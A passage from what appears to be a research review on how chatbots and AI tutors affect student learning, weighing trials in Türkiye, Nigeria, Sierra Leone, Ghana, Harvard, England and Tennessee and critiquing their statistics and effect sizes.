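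The evidence still supports the claim that people memorize less when they are confident they can get the information back, which is sensible for a phone number. The experiments did not show the popular claim that the internet damages memory in general.

Medical Xpress' *Cognitive offloading* (2016) describes a 2016 study by Storm, Stone and Aaron Benjamin that is more relevant to dependence. One group answered difficult trivia questions with Google and another from memory. Both then got easier questions and could use Google if they liked. Those who had just used it were more likely to use it again, and 30% of them did not try to answer even one easy question from memory, according to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*. They presumably knew some of the answers but had become less willing to try, a change that an ordinary unassisted test would miss. The experiment took only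 minutes, so it can't show whether such a habit lasts.

### Essays, presentations and code

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the most widely reported chatbot experiment, measured brain activity in 54 people from Boston-area universities as they wrote short essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. Electrodes on the scalp showed that electrical signals from different parts of the brain were most closely linked in people writing without tools and least closely linked in ChatGPT users. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

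Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker links in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt". Chow reported in TIME that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay" and were often copying and pasting by the end.

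The evidence for lasting harm is weak. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study with the design Kosmyna and colleagues used would need about 159 participants. Some of the study's comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. The fourth session reused topics participants had already written about and had no group that kept the same tool, so practice with the topic could have affected the results.

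Even if the measurements are sound, they do not show harm. Someone who writes fewer of an essay's sentences will have less brain activity connected with writing and more trouble quoting them. Stanković and colleagues point out that reciting a sentence is a poor test of understanding, and that the search-engine group quoted as well as the group with no tools. Kosmyna and colleagues did not test what participants learned about the essay topics. On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported similar warnings from other scientists.

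*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested knowledge after an unusually long delay. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university to use either ChatGPT or no AI, and gave them two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. About 45 days later, he invited them to a session without telling them its purpose and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 SD.

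That would be a large learning penalty, but the study's design and reporting make its size hard to trust. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Each student had prepared one topic, but the questions covered all of them. If there were five equally weighted topics, and the groups did equally well on the four they hadn't prepared, their scores on their own topic would have to differ by 55 points to produce an 11-point gap overall. Barcaui did not check whether the comparison group avoided AI. He also gave no test straight after the presentations, so his conclusion that ChatGPT users forgot faster assumes that both groups started at 100%. The paper's test statistic for study time, 4.92, can't be right, because the times reported for the two groups imply a value of about 10.8.

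ChatGPT users said they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, and the others 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this difference, the gap on the test shrank from 11 points to 6.5. Few students in the two groups had studied for similar lengths of time, so the adjusted figure is partly guesswork. The unadjusted gap may also be more useful to a school, because if a chatbot leads students to study less, the lost hours are part of its effect.

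Programming allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can give people the same task again. In *Fast and Forgettable*, Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) gave 22 students, most of them early in learning Python, two sets of four short tasks and 20 minutes for each set. The students did one set with another student and one with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant that could solve every task on the first attempt. A week later they repeated both sets alone.

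In Gardella and colleagues' experiment, students scored 14 points higher out of 100 with Copilot than with a human partner and rated the work as much less demanding. On the solo retest, they scored 4.8 points lower on the tasks they had first done with Copilot, but the confidence interval ran from −16.9 to 7.5, so the direction is uncertain. Scores fell 19 points more between the two sessions on the Copilot tasks than on the partner tasks, but 14 of those points come from Copilot's help in the first session. Because the comparison was with a human partner, the experiment can't show whether students would have learned more by working alone.

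Some of the students' comments fit the idea of offloading well. One said they had copied the task into Copilot without thinking about it, but had discussed strategies with their human partner before writing any code. Another, who knew Java but not Python, found Copilot useful as training wheels. That student offloaded the unfamiliar notation while keeping a skill learned elsewhere.

The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports the same split between performance and learning in a larger experiment. Students with AI did better on the programming task, but their conceptual understanding did not differ significantly from that of students with traditional resources. Shen and Tamkin found clearer harm to learning. As Contractor and Reyes summarise their experiment, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar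 programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on an unassisted test than those who learned it without one.

### Experiments in which people learned more with AI

The trial by Contractor and Reyes points the other way, and it is better designed than the studies by Kosmyna, Barcaui and Gardella. The 211 undergraduates worked in supervised computer rooms, one without AI and the other with a ChatGPT account open on every screen. Each student got an introductory text on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing to study and write about. Those with ChatGPT could have had it write the whole essay. About a week later, all but seven students came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, both without AI.

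In the July 2026 version of the paper, students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test and 5.1 points higher a week later. Both differences equal 0.27 SD, with confidence intervals from just above zero to about 0.5. Another version of the paper gives differences of 7.2 and 3.9 points. Essays written with AI were only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. But when writing on their own a week later, the students who had been allowed AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

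This result suggests that offloading does not always reduce learning. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but the students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They seem to have offloaded part of the drafting and used the time to study the topic, much as the people who saved one file had more attention for the next. They also enjoyed the work more, which could have helped.

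Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the immediate gain. About 17% of the AI group broke the rules on the first test, according to proctors or the students themselves, against 5% of the others. The students attended a selective college, and the weakest quarter, judged by grades or admission test scores, gained only about 0.05 SD. Being in the room also kept everyone at work for about the same time. Contractor and Reyes warn that students normally decide how long to spend, that many use AI to save time, and that their trial therefore does not imply that widespread AI use will raise learning.

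This makes their result easier to reconcile with Barcaui's. AI may help students learn more per hour of study but also lead them to study for fewer hours. The net effect would then depend on whether a school or teacher keeps study time from falling.

Other experiments also found gains. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned adults to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who practised with the tool put in less effort but improved more on a writing test a day later, although people asked to forecast the outcome had expected the tool to impair learning. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, and could not edit it, did as well as those who practised with the tool. The letter probably served as a worked example, which suits a short piece with a standard form. In an earlier experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, beginners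 aged 10 to 17 learned programming with an AI code generator. Contractor and Reyes put this group's advantage over beginners without the generator at 0.41 SD on a test a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments that tested people without AI. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, but individual results ranged from clear losses to very large gains. Many of the experiments used guided tutors or lessons led by a teacher, so the average is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects students who use it on their own.

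### Asking for explanations or for a finished essay

Contractor and Reyes had a language model classify the students' ChatGPT conversations to see whether the way they used it mattered. Some students mainly asked ChatGPT to explain ideas or comment on their own writing, while others had it do the work, usually by drafting the essay. The table gives each group's lead over the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

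| | Explanations or feedback | AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay written alone a week later | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Test on the same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays but had no advantage when they wrote alone, which suggests that their performance improved without learning. Those who asked for explanations gained little at first but appeared to retain more.

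The comparison can't establish that asking for explanations made the difference, because the students chose how to use ChatGPT. Suppose half of all students are curious and would score 60 on the later test without AI, and the other half are in a hurry and would score 40. The no-AI group contains both kinds and averages 50. If the curious students ask ChatGPT for explanations and the hurried ones ask for essays, the curious students will appear to gain 10 points and the hurried ones to lose 10, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Contractor and Reyes adjusted for grades, earlier knowledge and other characteristics, but they could not measure everything that leads a student to choose one kind of help.

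The groups are also small. About 43 students are in the first column and 29 in the second, and some are in both because they used ChatGPT in both ways. None of the four results from a week later is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and the gap between 0.29 and 0.19 on the test could easily be chance.

Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič found a similar pattern in 2024 among 32 undergraduates who spent ten weeks learning a web programming tool. InfoQ (2026) reports that students who relied more on AI to write and correct code got lower grades, while asking for explanations was not significantly linked to grades. Here too, the causation could run the other way, since struggling students have more reason to ask for finished code. A fair test would randomly assign the kind of help students get, as the Turkish high-school trial did with its guided and unrestricted chatbots.

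### From one session to years of school

In 2016 Risko said that there was not yet much research on the long-term consequences of offloading, according to a Cell Press article republished by Technology Networks. The chatbot experiments have added little on that question. They show that handing over mental work can reduce learning and that AI can increase it under other conditions, but laboratory experiments are poorly suited to measuring how often either happens. Contractor and Reyes gave their students lottery tickets for correct answers and kept them in the room for most of an hour, whereas a 15-year-old doing homework can stop as soon as the chatbot has finished.

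Most of the participants were also adults who had already learned to read, write and reason at school. An undergraduate who has ChatGPT draft an essay on gene editing may miss some facts about the topic, but already knows how to build an argument. A 12-year-old who does the same all year may miss the practice needed to learn that skill, which a test of facts a week later would not measure.

Whether small losses in understanding add up depends on how much each topic builds on the last. Suppose a student who uses a chatbot gains 90% of the understanding of each topic that they would have gained without it. The student stays at 90% if the topics are separate, but falls to about 59% after five topics if each depends fully on the one before. Maths is closer to the second case than history is. But teachers notice gaps and go back over old material, which could stop the loss from growing. Weekly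 revision may have helped pupils catch up in this way in the Nigerian trial of mixed practice.

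## Classroom trials with scheduled AI lessons

Several research teams have tested AI tutors in scheduled time, usually a lesson or an after-school session with a teacher in the room. Scheduling largely avoids the low take-up that Estonia has had. The trials therefore measure what AI does for students who use it under supervision, and a ministry that just handed out accounts would probably get worse results. The trial results vary widely. Turkish students who practised with a general-purpose chatbot did worse on an exam minutes later, while trials in Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Ghana, the United States and England found gains, some of them large.

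### The Turkish trial

Bastani and colleagues worked with about fifty maths classes in grades 9 to 11, with nearly 1,000 students. Each class had four 90-minute sessions over the term, covering about 15% of the maths curriculum. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then practised on a set of problems and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. The groups differed only during practice, when some classes used the general-purpose chatbot, some used the guided tutor, and the rest used their textbook and notes. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so students who had understood the practice could probably solve it. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, and outside graders marked them.

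The table shows average scores, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers.

| | Textbook and notes | General-purpose chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam minutes later | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The well-known figure of 17% comes from the second row. Students who had practised with the general-purpose chatbot scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than the comparison classes, which averaged 32.1. That is a drop of 17%, or 0.19 SD. The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores, probably because its hints helped students complete problems they could not yet do alone. Both versions also narrowed the gaps between students in practice scores but not in exam scores, so a teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

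When Bastani and colleagues asked the general-purpose chatbot for the answers, its reasoning was faulty 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. Even so, the lower exam scores seem to have come from students copying answers rather than from bad explanations. If faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worse on the exam problems that matched the ones the chatbot got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this, although students did do worse on those problems in practice. Both kinds of error also lowered practice scores by about the same amount, whereas students who were reading the solutions should have caught arithmetic errors more easily than faulty reasoning.

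Students used the guided tutor more than the general-purpose chatbot, sending it more messages per problem and spending 13% more time with it. Over the four sessions, they increasingly asked it for help or tried an answer of their own. With the general-purpose chatbot, all but a small share of conversations included a request for the answer or a pasted question. Students with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam because of it, but they had not.

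The well-known 17% loss is quite uncertain. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, and their main analysis includes only 44 of them, 13 with the general-purpose chatbot. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result from the original data, then applied methods designed for small numbers of groups. The estimate stayed at −5.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval became −12.4 to 1.5 points, or about 39% lower to 5% higher. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for teachers. Six of the 13 chatbot classes had a teacher with no class in another group, and without the adjustment the loss shrinks to 2 points. The gains during practice held up well under the same corrections.

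The best single estimate is still a loss, which fits the evidence of copying. The journal version's title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, is fair if "can" is read as a claim that harm is possible. The corrected interval for the guided tutor runs from −4.2 to 3.3 points, which excludes a gain of more than about 0.12 SD but not the 0.10 SD typical of school programmes. The guided tutor may therefore have helped a little, but the trial was too small to detect a gain of that size.

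The exam also came too early to measure lasting learning. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, the drawbacks of rereading appeared only on the later tests. If copying a solution is like rereading, an exam at the end of the lesson could understate the harm. This remains a guess because nobody tested the Turkish students again.

### Five trials that found gains

The other trials differ from the Turkish one, and from each other, in what the comparison group was doing.

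| Trial | AI lessons | Who supervised | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | Twelve 90-minute sessions after school | Teachers | No extra sessions | 0.24 SD higher |
| Sierra Leone, maths | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Teachers | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 SD higher |
| Ghana, maths | An hour a week for eight months | Students worked independently | Ordinary lessons only | 0.36 SD higher |
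| Harvard, physics | One lesson at home | Nobody | A class with active teaching | Median gain more than doubled |
| England, maths | Chats after wrong answers, over seven weeks | Human tutors checked each message | Human tutors, or prewritten hints | 66% correct on the next topic, against 61% and 56% |

The Nigerian programme combined an ordinary chatbot with a good deal of teaching. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated it for the World Bank in nine public secondary schools in Benin City. In June and July 2024, students of about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4. The teacher started each session with a prepared prompt that set Copilot up as a tutor, walked round to keep the pairs on task, and ended with a discussion. Students who wanted a place entered a lottery.

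At the end of the six weeks, everyone took a multiple-choice test on paper. The lottery winners scored 0.24 SD higher in English (the abstract gives 0.23) and 0.31 SD higher overall. The overall figure overstates the programme's benefit, because the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the winners had spent six weeks learning. The winners also scored 0.21 SD higher on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which is more persuasive evidence because the exam covered far more than the twelve sessions.

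The trial's main weakness is that many students did not take the final test. Only 64% of the 657 lottery winners and 50% of the 671 losers took it. The trial understated the gain if the losers who stayed away were mostly weak students, and overstated it if they were mostly good students who saw no point in sitting a test for a programme they had not attended. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far such dropout could have distorted the result, and the effect stayed positive. Excluding one large school also reduces the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. A gain is therefore likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

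Sierra Leone's trial is closer to what a government might do, because AI lessons took up part of the normal timetable. Google and its partner Fab AI ran it with 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classrooms. Teachers used Guided Learning, the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, in half of their maths lessons. They set the objectives, students worked in pairs with prepared prompts, and the class discussed the results. Students who were already good at maths gained more. Walker and colleagues report 1,423 students, perhaps because some missed a test. The trial had about as many classrooms as the one in Türkiye, so the margin of error around the 0.26 SD estimate is probably wide too.

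In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor that students reach through WhatsApp. Students in some schools got a phone for an hour a week on top of their usual maths lessons, and De Simone and colleagues cite a gain of 0.36 SD. But the study assigned whole schools, and only 11 took part, so one school with a new head teacher or a good maths department could produce a sizeable part of that gain.

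The Harvard trial had the most demanding comparison. Greg Kestin and colleagues split 194 introductory physics students into two groups. One studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the other learned it in class by solving problems together, and the groups swapped the following week. Students had learned more from this kind of class than from lectures in Deslauriers's study of Harvard physics courses. They still learned more with the AI tutor, and most took less than the hour the class lasted. Like the guided tutor in Türkiye, the AI tutor had the instructors' worked solutions in its prompt.

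Several differences may explain why it did so much better than its Turkish counterpart. The students were selected for one of the most competitive universities in the world, and they were learning new material instead of practising old topics. They could also go at their own pace, whereas the class moved at one speed for everybody. Contractor and Reyes note that such designs do not separate the effect of AI from the effect of choosing how long to study. A good self-paced text with worked solutions might have produced some of the same gain. Each student had one lesson of each kind and took the test straight afterwards, so the result is weak evidence about a whole course.

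### Human-checked AI tutoring in England

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, a maths platform that British schools build into their lessons. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

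After a chat with a tutor, more than 90% of students got the same question right on a second try, compared with 65% after a hint. That is weak evidence of learning, since they had just been discussing the question. The first question of the next unit is a better test because students answered it without help. They got it right 66.2% of the time if they had last worked with LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after only a hint. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors had a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it was probably at least as good as a human tutor working through the same chat window, but the trial does not establish that it was better. The evidence for its ten-point lead over hints is much stronger. Practice software provides hints, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between an AI tutor and the cheaper alternative.

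The supervising tutors found only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. They intervened mostly to change how it taught. About 44% of their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM was still asking questions when the student had lost patience. Estonian students also complain that Iti keeps questioning them for too long, and it has no human tutor to step in. The English trial tested LearnLM together with a tutor, so a ministry that bought only the model might not get the same result.

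Eedi assigned each chat separately, so a student could have a human tutor on Monday and LearnLM on Thursday. This design compares single sessions efficiently, but it can't show the effect of a term with either tutor. Eedi's *Launched* describes a second trial that should give better evidence on this, with 12 weeks of tutoring for 1,525 students in ten schools. The outcome is a standardized maths test, and results are promised for summer 2026. One group gets practice questions and videos, one gets human tutors, and two get AI tutors, one of which also receives information about the individual student. Human tutors again check every AI message before the student sees it, so this trial won't test an AI tutor working alone either.

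### Extra time, suppliers and early tests

The Nigerian lottery winners had up to 18 more hours of English than the losers, or about 13 at the average attendance of 72%. Some of the gain may come from those extra hours. De Simone and colleagues doubt it, because human tutoring usually has little effect unless it is one-to-one or in very small groups, and these sessions had about 30 students. This argument, like the similar one about Mindspark in Delhi, relies on comparing different programmes. A third group that spent the same hours with a teacher and no chatbot would show whether the extra time explains the gain, and De Simone and colleagues suggest a version of this for future research.

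The comparison with Delhi also calls for some caution about the size of the Nigerian effect. Students in Delhi attended roughly 75 hours of sessions, shared between subjects, and gained 0.23 SD in Hindi. The Nigerian students gained as much in English from 13 hours. Students may learn far more efficiently with Copilot than with Mindspark, but a short programme with a test written around its syllabus also tends to show larger effects than a long one with a broad test. The gain on the school exam suggests that the choice of test does not fully explain the result.

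The Sierra Leone trial best addresses the objection about extra time, because the AI lessons were part of the timetable. But the lessons changed in several ways at once. Pair work, clear objectives and class discussion could all raise scores without any AI, particularly where ordinary lessons consist mostly of copying from the board. Which change worked may not matter to schools that can adopt all of them, but it should matter a great deal to a government planning to give students Gemini accounts without changing the lessons.

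Suppliers were involved in most of these studies. Google helped to run the trials in Sierra Leone and England, Rori's developer took part in the Ghanaian study, and the Harvard instructors were testing a tutor they had built. The findings should be replicated, but the suppliers' involvement is not a reason to dismiss them. Bastani and colleagues built their own tutor too, and still reported that it did not improve exam scores. The World Bank does not sell Copilot, though it has since started its own AI tutoring programme in Peru.

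The timing of the tests is a more serious problem. Harvard students were tested straight after the lesson, English students when they reached the next unit, and Nigerian students at the end of the programme. None of these tests measured what students could do months later. The North Carolina trial of ASSISTments found a gain a year after students stopped using the software, but no comparable result exists for these AI lessons.

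### Six weeks worth "two years of schooling"

The most quoted claim from Nigeria is that six weeks with Copilot produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary school. De Simone and colleagues got there by dividing the effect by the amount that a Nigerian student normally learns in a year:

years of schooling = effect of the programme ÷ normal gain in one year

The Nigerian study of Copilot equates its effect of 0.24 SD in English with 1.5 years of learning, and its overall effect of 0.31 SD with 2 years. Both conversions imply that students normally gain only about 0.16 SD a year. The large number of years therefore reflects how little students learn in Nigerian schools as much as it reflects Copilot's effect. In Uruguay, where primary pupils' maths scores rose by about 2.6 SD in three years, an effect of 0.24 SD would be worth roughly a quarter of a year. The subjects, ages and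 tests differ, so neither figure is the true one, but the same effect can look about six times as large when it is compared with a smaller yearly gain.

The conversion has other weaknesses. The 2-year figure includes knowledge of AI, which ordinary English lessons do not teach, so expressing it in years of school makes little sense. The 1.5-year figure equates a gain on a test of a few weeks' topics with progress on everything a student learns in a year. In 18 months at school, a student also learns maths, science and much else that the programme left out.

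De Simone and colleagues also convert the gain into years of schooling in a high-performing system. The programme is worth 0.3 of such a year if its effect lasts one year, and 0.9 if it lasts for the three years of school these students have left. The trial has no data on how long the effect lasts.

The forecast for a longer programme is harder to believe. Each day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 SD, with no sign of the benefit levelling off. Extending that trend to 36 weeks with full attendance gives a gain of 2.2 SD, which would lift a middle student above about 98% of the others. Even if students attended half the sessions, the forecast gain would be 1.2 SD. But twelve sessions are too few to show when gains would start to level off, and the students who attended most often had also done better in earlier exams. None of the year-long programmes of practice software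 produced a gain close to this.

The programme may still be good value. The pilot cost about $48 a student, which is a quarter of Estonia's budget per student, and the Copilot accounts were free. A lasting gain of even 0.1 SD at that price would compare well with most things schools spend money on.

### Stanford's review

Walker and colleagues published the widest survey of this research in November 2026. It covers 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in March, and 42 of the 52 concern tools for students. To find the 32 new papers, the reviewers used a language model to screen candidates and then read 97 papers themselves. A few of the 52 don't involve chatbots, including one of the oldest, which tested smart glasses that show teachers which students are stuck.

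Results on unassisted tests are mixed, even among tools meant for learning. Taiwanese tenth-graders who used ChatGPT's study mode for inquiry tasks did better at argument and critical thinking than classmates who gave each other feedback. At an American university, students who had an AI tutor for a semester of discrete maths did better on homework but not on the exam, much like the Turkish students with the guided tutor. When 344 English students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts, those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, although students preferred the chatbot.

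As with practice software, these results vary partly because the comparison groups differ. The Nigerian comparison students got nothing extra, whereas comparison students who took notes already had to select and rephrase what they read. The Harvard result doesn't fit this pattern. Trials that compare one tutor design with another have also produced conflicting results.

Despite its size, the review also leaves the Nigerian, Ghanaian and Harvard trials out of its tables, probably because the search covered mainly one preprint server. Adding them would make the short-term results more favourable. Most of the new student studies took place in universities and only five in American schools, so there is least evidence for the age group that national programmes serve.

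Walker and colleagues found very little research on lasting effects to review. The follow-up tests that still showed a gain were given three days to a week after the AI lessons. The Khanmigo trial, which let students decide whether to ask the AI, found no significant overall gain on its delayed test. Barcaui gave a surprise test after about 45 days and found a loss, though its size is doubtful.

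## Trials in which students chose whether to ask the AI

A few recent American trials let students decide, one problem at a time, whether to ask the AI for help. In all of them, most students asked rarely or not at all. These trials are the closest evidence on what a national rollout would do, because a ministry that opens accounts for a whole country can't tell each student to work with the AI, as teachers did in the scheduled lessons.

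### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. These schools already gave students who were behind in maths a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, usually in groups of four to eight. In each school, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued with worksheets, small-group teaching and, in 14 of the 18 schools, practice software.

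Khan Academy chose exercises at each student's level, using the student's latest score on MAP, a standardized test that the district gives three times a year. Students had to practice, but they could choose whether to ask for help from Khanmigo, a tutor that guided them without giving answers and opened with one click. The software was free, time was set aside and a teacher was in the room, so the usual obstacles to using an educational program were missing.

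The MAP tests also provided the main results. The confidence intervals here are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.

| School year | Practice per assigned student | Effect of assignment (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.7 hours | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| 2025–26 | 10.8 hours | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Both years combined | – | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |

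The effect may have grown because students practised more in the second year, but the difference between the years could also be due to chance. Measuring progress within each school term gives a slightly more certain result: a gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. That would move a student from the 25th percentile to just above the 26th.

These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions because their scores improved, about 40% of the sample by spring 2026. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the students whom the programme had helped most. In the second year, students in the assigned grades spent on average 61% of their terms in the sessions. Dividing the effect of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. This assumes that students stopped benefiting when they left. If they kept some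 of the benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

The MAP results may also overstate the programme's effect, because Khan Academy used the same test to choose the exercises. Tennessee's state test has no such link to the software. Oreopoulos and Low registered it in advance as a second main outcome, but its results were not ready when they published their paper in August 2026. The trial provides little evidence about whether the gains last. Students who had used Khanmigo in the first year had no detectable advantage the following autumn, but their initial gain had been very small.

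The trial can't directly show how much of the gain came from the AI, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared their result with an earlier study by Taryn Eames and colleagues, who used differences between classrooms to estimate how much students learn from Khan Academy without AI. Their estimates were 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students mastered new skills most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The actual gain in the second year, 0.084 SD, is within that range, so Khanmigo may have contributed nothing.

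The tutor may still have contributed a little. Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less per hour, and everyone in the Tennessee sessions had started behind, so a result near the top of the range is better than expected. Oreopoulos and Low attribute this to the supervised sessions, which is plausible, but their design can't rule out some help from the tutor.

Among students who had Khanmigo, each extra skill mastered per week went with a score 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Chatting more with Khanmigo also went with slightly higher scores, but that link vanished after adjustment for the skills mastered. If Khanmigo helped students master skills, this adjustment would hide that benefit, so the result is only limited evidence against the tutor.

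The whole package cost about $15 per student per year, because the schools were already paying for the sessions. Even an effect of 0.06 SD is good value at that price, although most of the value probably came from the exercises.

### What students wrote to Khanmigo

Students' infrequent use of the tutor helps explain why it added so little. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages from the second year to their work on about 100,000 exercises. Although 96% of the students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

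Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by type.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

The unrelated messages included a request for an essay on the history of pizza. The short answers are harder to judge, because a student who types 48 when a guided tutor asks for 6 times 8 is using the tutor as intended. Some of these students were probably thinking about the problem, so the 14.5% understates how many messages involved some mathematical thought. It does show that students seldom put their own confusion into words.

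Students likely have several reasons for not asking the AI. Asking takes immediate effort for a later, uncertain benefit. A student who is lost may not know what to ask. Some mistakes need no tutor, because the student sees the error as soon as the program marks the answer wrong.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by itself soon after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, so having to click an icon does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

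Khan Academy's leaders reached a similar conclusion. Three years after the launch, they told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students, in an interview that Oreopoulos and Low cite. The organisation has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo becomes active throughout practice without the student asking. Schools got this version only after the trial ended, so its effect is unknown. It could work better than the change in January if the tutor responds to mistakes as they happen, because students with only an open chat window still have to start the conversation themselves. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging but uncertain results from a short experiment that combined AI help with a mastery rule.

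Students in these sessions had little opportunity to become dependent on Khanmigo. Most of them used the practice software but seldom turned to the chatbot for help, and it did not give them answers when they asked.

### An AI reading tutor with human encouragement

Students who won't use an AI tutor on their own might do so if a person encourages them. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 355 children in two American school districts, using an unnamed AI reading tutor. Every child had the tutor and was supposed to use it for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. A lottery decided which children also got a human helper, who worked with two to five of them at a time.

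The helpers spent about ten minutes asking the children how they were doing, kept them working on the AI tutor for 15 minutes, and ended with a short discussion. They did not teach reading themselves. The helpers were staff of an after-school programme in one district and, in the other, middle-school students who did well in English and had a free period.

| | After-school programme | During the school day |
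|---|---|---|
| Children without a helper who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Their average use per week | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Extra stories read per week with a helper | 0.2 (71% more) | 0.9 (80% more) |
| Effect of a helper on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

The helpers increased use even though their sessions left only half as much time for the AI tutor. But they did not increase the share of children who ever used it, and the extra minute in the after-school programme could be due to chance. Neither effect on reading scores was distinguishable from zero.

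The children used the tutor too little for an improvement in reading to be likely. The company behind the tutor says that children begin to benefit at about 30 minutes a week, but even with a helper they averaged about 3 minutes a week in one district and 10 in the other. Over the whole study, the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use per child after school and 98 minutes during the school day. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. The trial also had no group without the AI tutor, so it could measure only the effect of adding a helper, not the effect of the tutor itself.

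The main problem was that children did not log on. Those without a helper used the tutor in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. In the weeks when they used it, they spent an average of 13 minutes on it after school and 26 minutes during the school day. Robinson and colleagues don't know why. Some children may have found the tutor dull, and some teachers may have given them other work, which could have been just as useful.

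Among the children without a helper, those who used the tutor tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education. A tutor that few children use may therefore give the least help to those who could benefit most. If it works, it would widen the gap between them and their classmates.

Other reading tutors seem to have similar problems. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* reports that some American states are spending millions on AI reading tutors such as Amira, although most children don't use them long enough to benefit. Susanna Loeb, one of Robinson's co-authors, said there that no solid research shows AI tutoring working at scale in the United States.

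### The dispute over the Maryland trial

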